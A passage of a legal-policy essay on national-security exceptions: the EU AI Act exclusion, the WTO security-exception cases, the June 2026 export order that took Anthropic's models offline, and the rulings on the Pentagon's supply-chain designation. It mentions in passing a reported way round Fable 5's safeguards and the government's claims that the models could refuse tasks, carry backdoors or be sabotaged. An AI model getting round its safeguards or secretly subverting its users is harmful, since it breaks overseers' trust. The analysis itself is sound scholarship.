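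Other laws still apply to an excluded system. Suppose the company that built a face-recognition system for an intelligence service had collected the training photographs itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also excludes national-security activities, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 reasoning limits this exclusion to purely governmental work. On that reading, the company would need a lawful basis for using the photographs. If the service ran the system on footage from a private railway operator, EU privacy law could cover the operator's part, in which case the Charter would apply too. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so a traveller could also challenge the surveillance under it.

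These laws would protect the traveller's data better than they would protect her from an incorrect match. The GDPR requires accurate personal data and an impact assessment for risky processing, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's technical file or detailed duties on testing and robustness. It also does not apply to systems that handle no personal data, which may include a drone's navigation software and some tools for defending computer networks. Any duty to test such systems has to come from national law, a contract or the military's own rules.

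Vogiatzoglou doubts that many firms will find it profitable to build systems solely for security agencies, because a system they also sell to the police must comply with the Act anyway. This is plausible for general software but less so for specialist surveillance tools, whose makers may have few customers outside government.

### Russia's blockade and the trade panel's test

Trade law has a similar exception, and governments rely on it when they restrict exports for security reasons. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) ordinarily forbids export bans and quotas. But Article XXI(b) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or if it is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international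 relations". The WTO's agreement on services has a parallel clause, which matters for AI because renting access to a model over the internet looks more like a service than a good.

Governments rarely litigated the exception until Ukraine complained about Russia in 2016. Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from crossing its territory directly. Shipments had to detour through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and some goods could not cross at all. Russia argued that invoking Article XXI ended the case. The United States, which was not a party, agreed that the panel of three trade experts could make no finding on the matter.

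In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the drafters had listed three situations to limit a state's discretion, and that the list would limit nothing if each state could decide for itself whether one of those situations existed. It concluded that invoking the exception does not shield a challenged measure from all scrutiny.

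The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it. It held that an emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. Russia was reluctant to name its emergency and instead put a "hypothetical question" about unrest across a border, refugees and foreign sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a Ukrainian trade document that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this, noting that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016. It considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the conflict, so a state can apparently rely on an emergency it caused.

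The panel reviewed only whether Russia had defined its security interests in good faith. A state may generally define its own essential interests, but it cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting. The measure must also be plausibly connected to that interest. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel thought this was only part of the explanation, because the dispute over the agreement was connected to the events that led to the conflict. It called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory".

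Russia alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary, so the panel did not ask whether sealing the trucks and letting them through would have been enough. Russia therefore won, although the panel had rejected its argument that nobody could review its claim.

A government can fail the good-faith test. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's conduct after the country broke off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a business that was pirating the broadcaster's channels, because it saw no plausible link between that failure and the country's security.

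Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels concentrate on when a state may act and pay too little attention to what it does. The European judgments of 2020 are stricter because they require a real threat and also limit the measure taken in response. If legislators copied the trade-law standard into an AI law, a country at war could suspend almost any safety test that had a plausible connection with the war, even one that took little time.

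### The metal tariffs and the missing appeal body

In 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged them. The United States argued mainly that the world's excess steel capacity was the emergency. Its evidence in the Chinese case included a G7 communiqué and a statement from a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Both expressed concern about overcapacity and called for cooperation, which is not how governments usually describe an emergency. The panel ruled that Article XXI did not justify the duties (WTO, 2022), and the other three panels reached the same result.

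The IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) asks what would have happened if the United States had pointed to a different emergency. This matters for AI because the United States could defend a ban on selling advanced chips to China by citing military tension between the two countries, or by arguing that the chips indirectly supply the Chinese armed forces. Either claim would be much stronger than one about surplus steel. A ban that also covered close allies would be harder to defend.

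The American government holds that panels should never decide such questions. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, written for Norway's case, argues that the words "taken in time of" grammatically describe the action, and that the treaty lets the state taking the action judge whether it is necessary. It argues that the state therefore also judges whether an emergency exists. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most other WTO members, and every panel to consider the question, have disagreed.

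Losing the cases had few consequences for the United States. It said it did not intend to remove the duties (NDTV, 2022). It also appealed the ruling in China's case, although the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Under WTO rules, members do not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the winner cannot get authorisation to retaliate until they adopt it. Kobayashi (2024), in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, calls this an "empty appeal". The EU, China and others have set up a substitute arbitration procedure, but the United States has not joined it. In June 2025 Trump raised the metal duties to 50 per cent for most countries.

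Turkey had already retaliated in 2018, arguing that the US duties were really safeguards, which are temporary protections against a surge of imports. Other states may sometimes answer safeguards with duties of their own. In December 2023 a panel ruled against Turkey because the United States had imposed its duties as security measures. This ruling is compatible with those of 2022, although Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules* (2023) describes it as cutting against them. The panel in China's case had also held that the safeguards rules did not apply. As Kobayashi explains, that question depended on whether the duties came within the field of the security exception, not on whether they met its conditions. A government can therefore block one form of retaliation by invoking security, even if its claim later fails.

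According to the IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the United States proposed in March 2026 that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of the security exception. Each state would decide both whether its action is necessary and whether an emergency exists, and a panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. Three-quarters of the members would have to agree. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. That has been true of the American metal duties, though largely because the United States disabled the body that could have made the rulings on them final.

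The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it emphasised a remedy for the states affected. They could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which lets a state harmed by a measure seek to rebalance trade concessions without proving that the measure was illegal. The government that took the measure would remain the judge of its own security but might have to offset the harm. The March proposal leaves unclear whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy. Legislators could adapt the idea to AI by letting a ministry skip a test but making it compensate anyone the untested system injures.

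In the most prominent WTO ruling since then, a panel found on 30 January 2026 that American clean-energy tax credits favouring domestic products broke trade rules, according to the South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* notes that the United States based its entire defence on the exception for public morals, which it said Chinese trade practices offended, and not on the security exception. The United States claims an unlimited right to invoke national security, so on its own theory it could have ended the case by doing so. Its decision not to suggests that even a government making that claim may see some disadvantage in using the exception.

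### What a test case on the AI Act would settle

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the AI Act's national-security exclusion. In the master's thesis *Beyond the Scope?*, Laag asks whether the developer or the user decides that a system is exclusively for national security. A case could begin when a regulator asks a company for the technical file on a face-recognition system, and the company replies that it built the system only for an intelligence service. A national court could then refer the question to the Court of Justice. A dispute over one of the Act's bans could come sooner, because the bans have applied since February 2025 and the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties.

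The Court would have to decide who must prove that a purpose is exclusive, whether a minister's certificate is enough proof, and whether its 2020 definition of national security applies to the Act. If that definition applies, a government could not exclude ordinary policing from the Act by assigning it to its intelligence service. Cases that involve both policing and national security, such as a search for a bomb plot, would remain difficult. If someone challenged the exclusion itself, the Court would also have to resolve Vogiatzoglou's dispute over private suppliers. A ruling in her favour would have the largest effect, because companies would owe safety duties even for systems built only for intelligence services.

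The Court would find it much harder to require a genuine and present threat, because the drafters made the exclusion depend on purpose alone.

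## How export controls became a power over AI models

Governments invoke national security both to exempt their own agencies from AI rules and to impose rules on AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide the same evening. The department relied on export controls, which Congress had designed mainly for goods, software and technical designs that leave the country.

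### The Export Control Reform Act

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, to keep them from adding significantly to another country's military potential. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence to ship a product to a particular country.

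The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most American agencies to publish proposed rules, take public comments and give reasons that a judge can later review. Congress exempted nearly everything the bureau does under the 2018 act from these requirements. A company can still sue if it believes an order violates the Constitution or that officials plainly had no power to issue it. But it generally cannot win by showing that the officials had weak evidence or explained their decision badly, which is how companies often win cases against other regulators.

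Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A chip designer in California may need a licence to show a controlled design to an Indian colleague in the same office, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

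The bureau can also act without changing its list. It can privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for certain exports. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Speed and secrecy are useful because a buyer who learned that a sale would need a licence next month would try to complete it this month. But a company that receives a letter cannot find out whether its competitors have received one too.

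Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). So one department can impose a licence requirement alone, although it consults the other three before deciding whether to grant a licence.

### Model weights and paid chip licences

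Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced AI models on the export control list for the first time. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless their developers had already published the weights. It did not restrict customers abroad from using a model over the internet.

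The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Under the rule, a developer could count the operations used in training and know in advance whether it needed a licence. After the administration abandoned the rule, the department had no ready entry on its list for a model like Anthropic's.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to collect money on chip exports that needed its permission. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25 per cent payment. Until then, the bureau had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Under a January 2026 rule, it considers them case by case, and an independent laboratory in the United States must first confirm that the chips do not exceed the permitted performance. The chips come from Taiwan,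 so they must enter the United States for the test, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent import duty on them, exempting most chips that stay in the country.

Congress had forbidden the department to charge any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government can answer that the charge is an import duty under a different statute, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in America. The Congressional Research Service considers both questions unresolved and doubts that a suitable plaintiff will come forward. Chip companies have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if it lost. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to ask to see company records.

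A payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. If the laboratory test and the performance limits deal with the danger, the bureau could license the sale without charging for it, and if they do not, the money is no reason to allow it. A trade panel applying the security exception in GATT Article XXI would have grounds to ask which interest the government was protecting. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, the arrangement at least has published terms, so Congress and the courts can examine it.

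### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the order. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed official as saying that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

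Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He wrote that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

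The public found out because Anthropic announced the order that night, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that several less capable models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. If so, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used the other models.

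Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the government has not published an assessment that would let anyone check the company's account. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself, pointing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers could have believed this and still worried about one gap, but their view makes it harder for the government to justify not publishing its evidence.

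Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology to control. That process is one of the few procedural duties Congress left in the act, and Lutnick had cited the same part of the law as a source of his power.

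### Release by negotiation

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again to say that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that he was lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing its models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages from the letter. The list covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Anthropic's partners abroad had to wait. The letter did not exempt Fable 5.

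The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work. The new ones may be good policy, but Anthropic made them while the department controlled whether the company could sell its main product.

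One customer, Legion LegalTech, had gone to court in the meantime. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing that the government had exceeded the 2018 act and the president's emergency economic powers, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The act leaves courts little else to review. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company, so no judge ruled on whether the department had the power it used.

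The law firm HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that negotiating with the government may bring faster and better results than suing it. This is sound advice for a company that is losing sales every day, but if every company follows it, no court will decide how far the power extends. The episode lasted 18 days, while the Supreme Court took more than seven weeks even in *Youngstown*, an unusually quick case.

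In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the best case for the order. Loveless argues that if officials believed a weakness could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Richelieu similarly justified acting on conjecture, provided the remedy did no permanent harm. The shutdown largely met that condition because the models came back intact, though customers lost weeks of access.

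But nobody settled the merits later. The department alone judged the danger, set no end date and gave the company no reasons to answer. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. Anthropic could not have solved that problem, which was separate from any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. If Lutnick had put his reasons in the letter, even in a classified annex, the company would have known which of the two problems it had to address. He could also have made the order expire after 30 days unless he renewed it, which would not have delayed the shutdown.

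### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had a plausible legal framework, though the facts were unclear. He thought the framework's strength depended on exactly what the department was controlling.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But when a customer uses Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

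The department could instead claim authority over the model's dangerous answers. Its regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreign user build such a tool might count as an export. To ban all foreign access on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

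Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written after the letter became public, is more sceptical that using the model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. In 2016 the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

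The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that does not count as a release of the source code, it is hard to see why distillation should count as a release.

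The letter's text also undercuts the theory about dangerous answers. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build. He also relied on a regulation about the military-intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. It also cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all then still on the bureau's website, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control.

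The sceptical argument is stronger on hosted access, which the order mainly affected. Rozenshtein is probably right that the department could control the weights, so an order limited to weights might have survived a lawsuit. He also notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill was still pending in June. Congress had not refused this power outright, whereas it had refused to authorise seizures before Truman took the steel mills. But a judge could reasonably infer from the bill that the House did not think the department already had the power.

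### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had approved a gentler approach to dangerous models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

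The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether companies that joined could share their models with foreign governments. The executive order does not settle which models are covered either, because Trump left "covered frontier model" undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*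 (2026) observes.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name. He points to OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI agreed to these steps, but the government had just forced its main competitor's models offline. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

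The best support for Conner's argument came from Kessler. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An article in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. That may be correct, but courts can block a system only if someone challenges it, and a company that complies with a request has no order to challenge.

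The administration argues that powerful models create real security problems, which it can solve faster by working with industry than by regulating it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A voluntary process can also change as quickly as the models do. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli praises the framework for checking models for dangerous abilities without turning Washington into "the national software-release office".

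Oktenli also defends leaving out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can modify such a model in thousands of ways, so a test of the original would soon be out of date. This is true, but a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a test before release matters more for a dangerous open-weight model than for one that a company can switch off.

The secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. If the government published the test questions, developers could train their models to score well on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities most worry American officials. Publishing the rules on who must be consulted, for how long and with what right of reply would reveal neither the questions nor those abilities. Even Oktenli wants the administration to publish the categories of ability that trigger its interest.

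The framework is voluntary, so it sets no law aside, but in practice a company may give up its choice of release date and first customers. The 30-day limit applies to the government's early access, not to the staggered release that may follow. Conner imagines a president giving his own party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other party's. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the excluded party might never find out.

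Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, and thinks the June order may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant that power by statute and to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rasser's review agency would meet most of these demands. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, so the dispute is more about who checks the power than about whether the government should have it.

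### Requests to pause research

A security agency could also ask a company to hold back without ordering it to. Suppose an AI company's models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages and bank payments, and the NSA asked the company to pause that research. The company could legally refuse, since a request doesn't change the law, but after June it might worry about what the government would do next.

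The case for some secrecy would be much stronger than it was in June. Engineers need time to replace a broken code, and anyone who reads about the flaw before the replacement is finished can exploit it. But the NSA would not be a neutral judge of how long that takes. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and it could use an unpublished weakness until someone repaired it. A private request also needs no end date, and the public might never hear of it.

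A long pause could also delay repairs to the codes while researchers elsewhere kept looking for the same flaws. An independent cryptographer with security clearance could review each restricted finding after a fixed period and decide whether engineers had repaired enough systems for the company to publish it.

### The EU's dual-use regulation

The European Union controls similar exports under Regulation (EU) 2021/821. Member states grant the licences, and their authorities can also privately tell an exporter that it needs one for a product not on the common list. They can do this only for certain dangers, such as use in weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or surveillance that a government may use for repression.

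A member state can also restrict an unlisted product more generally, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must promptly notify the European Commission and give its precise reasons, and the Commission publishes the measure. The government still judges the danger, but exporters can challenge its decision in the national courts.

The regulation is unclear on whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export. It covers companies that make software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, but a user who receives only the model's answers arguably gets neither software nor technology. It also has no general deemed-export rule. A government that used the regulation against a European AI company could try to cut off customers abroad, but it would have little power to stop a foreign engineer in Paris from using the model. The company would therefore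 have less reason to switch the model off for everyone.

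## Two court rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

No judge ruled on the June export order, but two federal courts reviewed the same administration's earlier decision to exclude Anthropic from defence work. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, struck down an exclusion the Pentagon had based on one supply-chain statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel exclusion under another statute by two votes to one. Both exclusions date from the same day and rest largely on the same memorandum, so we can compare unusually closely how far the judges were willing to test a security claim.

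### The demand and the ban

Lin sets out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for defence users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

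That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

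On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

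The formal determination followed on 3 March and rested on two statutes. Anthropic could challenge the part based on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in an ordinary trial court, but Congress had assigned disputes over 41 U.S.C. § 4713 to the D.C. Circuit alone. The company filed challenges in both courts on 9 March.

### Lin's ruling

In 2010, Congress passed what became § 3252 to protect military computer systems from tampering. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier when there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The department's entire explanation of why Anthropic posed that risk was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Michael dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

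Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. Lin found nothing in the record to support this. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, or see what users ask it. An installed model changes only when a new version completely replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test that version first.

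The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned of a shutdown during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that a future version might be sabotaged. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could put something harmful into an update if they wanted to. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in having argued with the department and explained its reasons in public.

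She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing joint projects using Anthropic's Mythos model.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is good evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that they had no other fears. An official who thought a supplier might sabotage its product would be unlikely to force it to keep delivering. He might do so, however, if he thought the product was indispensable and worried that the supplier would restrict or withdraw it. Michael's email is harder to explain by either fear, because two days earlier he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

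Lin then ruled on three kinds of claim. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. If it did, the government had to prove it would have taken them anyway. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. The government replied that the refusal to sign would have been reason enough for the measures. Lin was not persuaded, because the same two limits had applied for two years and nobody had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

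On due process, she held that the government must normally warn a domestic company, and hear its answer, before calling it a security risk and barring it from contracts. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, about a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The department had shown no urgency, and a hearing would have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about backdoors. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed its whole record on the public docket.

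Lin held that open disagreement over a contract is not sabotage or subversion by an adversary under the statute. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He was supposed to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but sent six committees identical letters that discussed none. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating with Anthropic supplied it. The government admitted that no statute allowed the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

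Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to drop a supplier, which is the kind of argument that defeated Truman in *Youngstown*. Lin found that the company had only mentioned the relevant procurement statutes in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She still blocked agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliation without due process, and she refused to delay her injunction even for seven days. The department could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

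### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some reluctance to intervene. On 8 April Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

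In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. Section 4713, which Congress enacted in 2018, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that this whole definition refers to people with hostile intentions.

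The majority relied on dictionary definitions, in which to manipulate can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny can mean "to decline to grant or allow". Both appear in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function, however good its reasons. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

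The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. According to press reports in the record, the operation was the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had no remote off-switch, but the majority did not consider this decisive, because the company shapes each new version in training and the department could not rely on models "trapped in amber".

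Lin had described similar incidents less dramatically. The refusals the government cited in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. These details make the risk look smaller, though Hegseth may still have had some basis for predicting one.

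Anthropic's procedural and constitutional claims also failed. The department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had answered, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority concluded that any mistake about earlier notice was therefore harmless, and that the need to move quickly justified acting before hearing from the company. On free speech, it held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

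Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts involving deception. In her view, the law therefore did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

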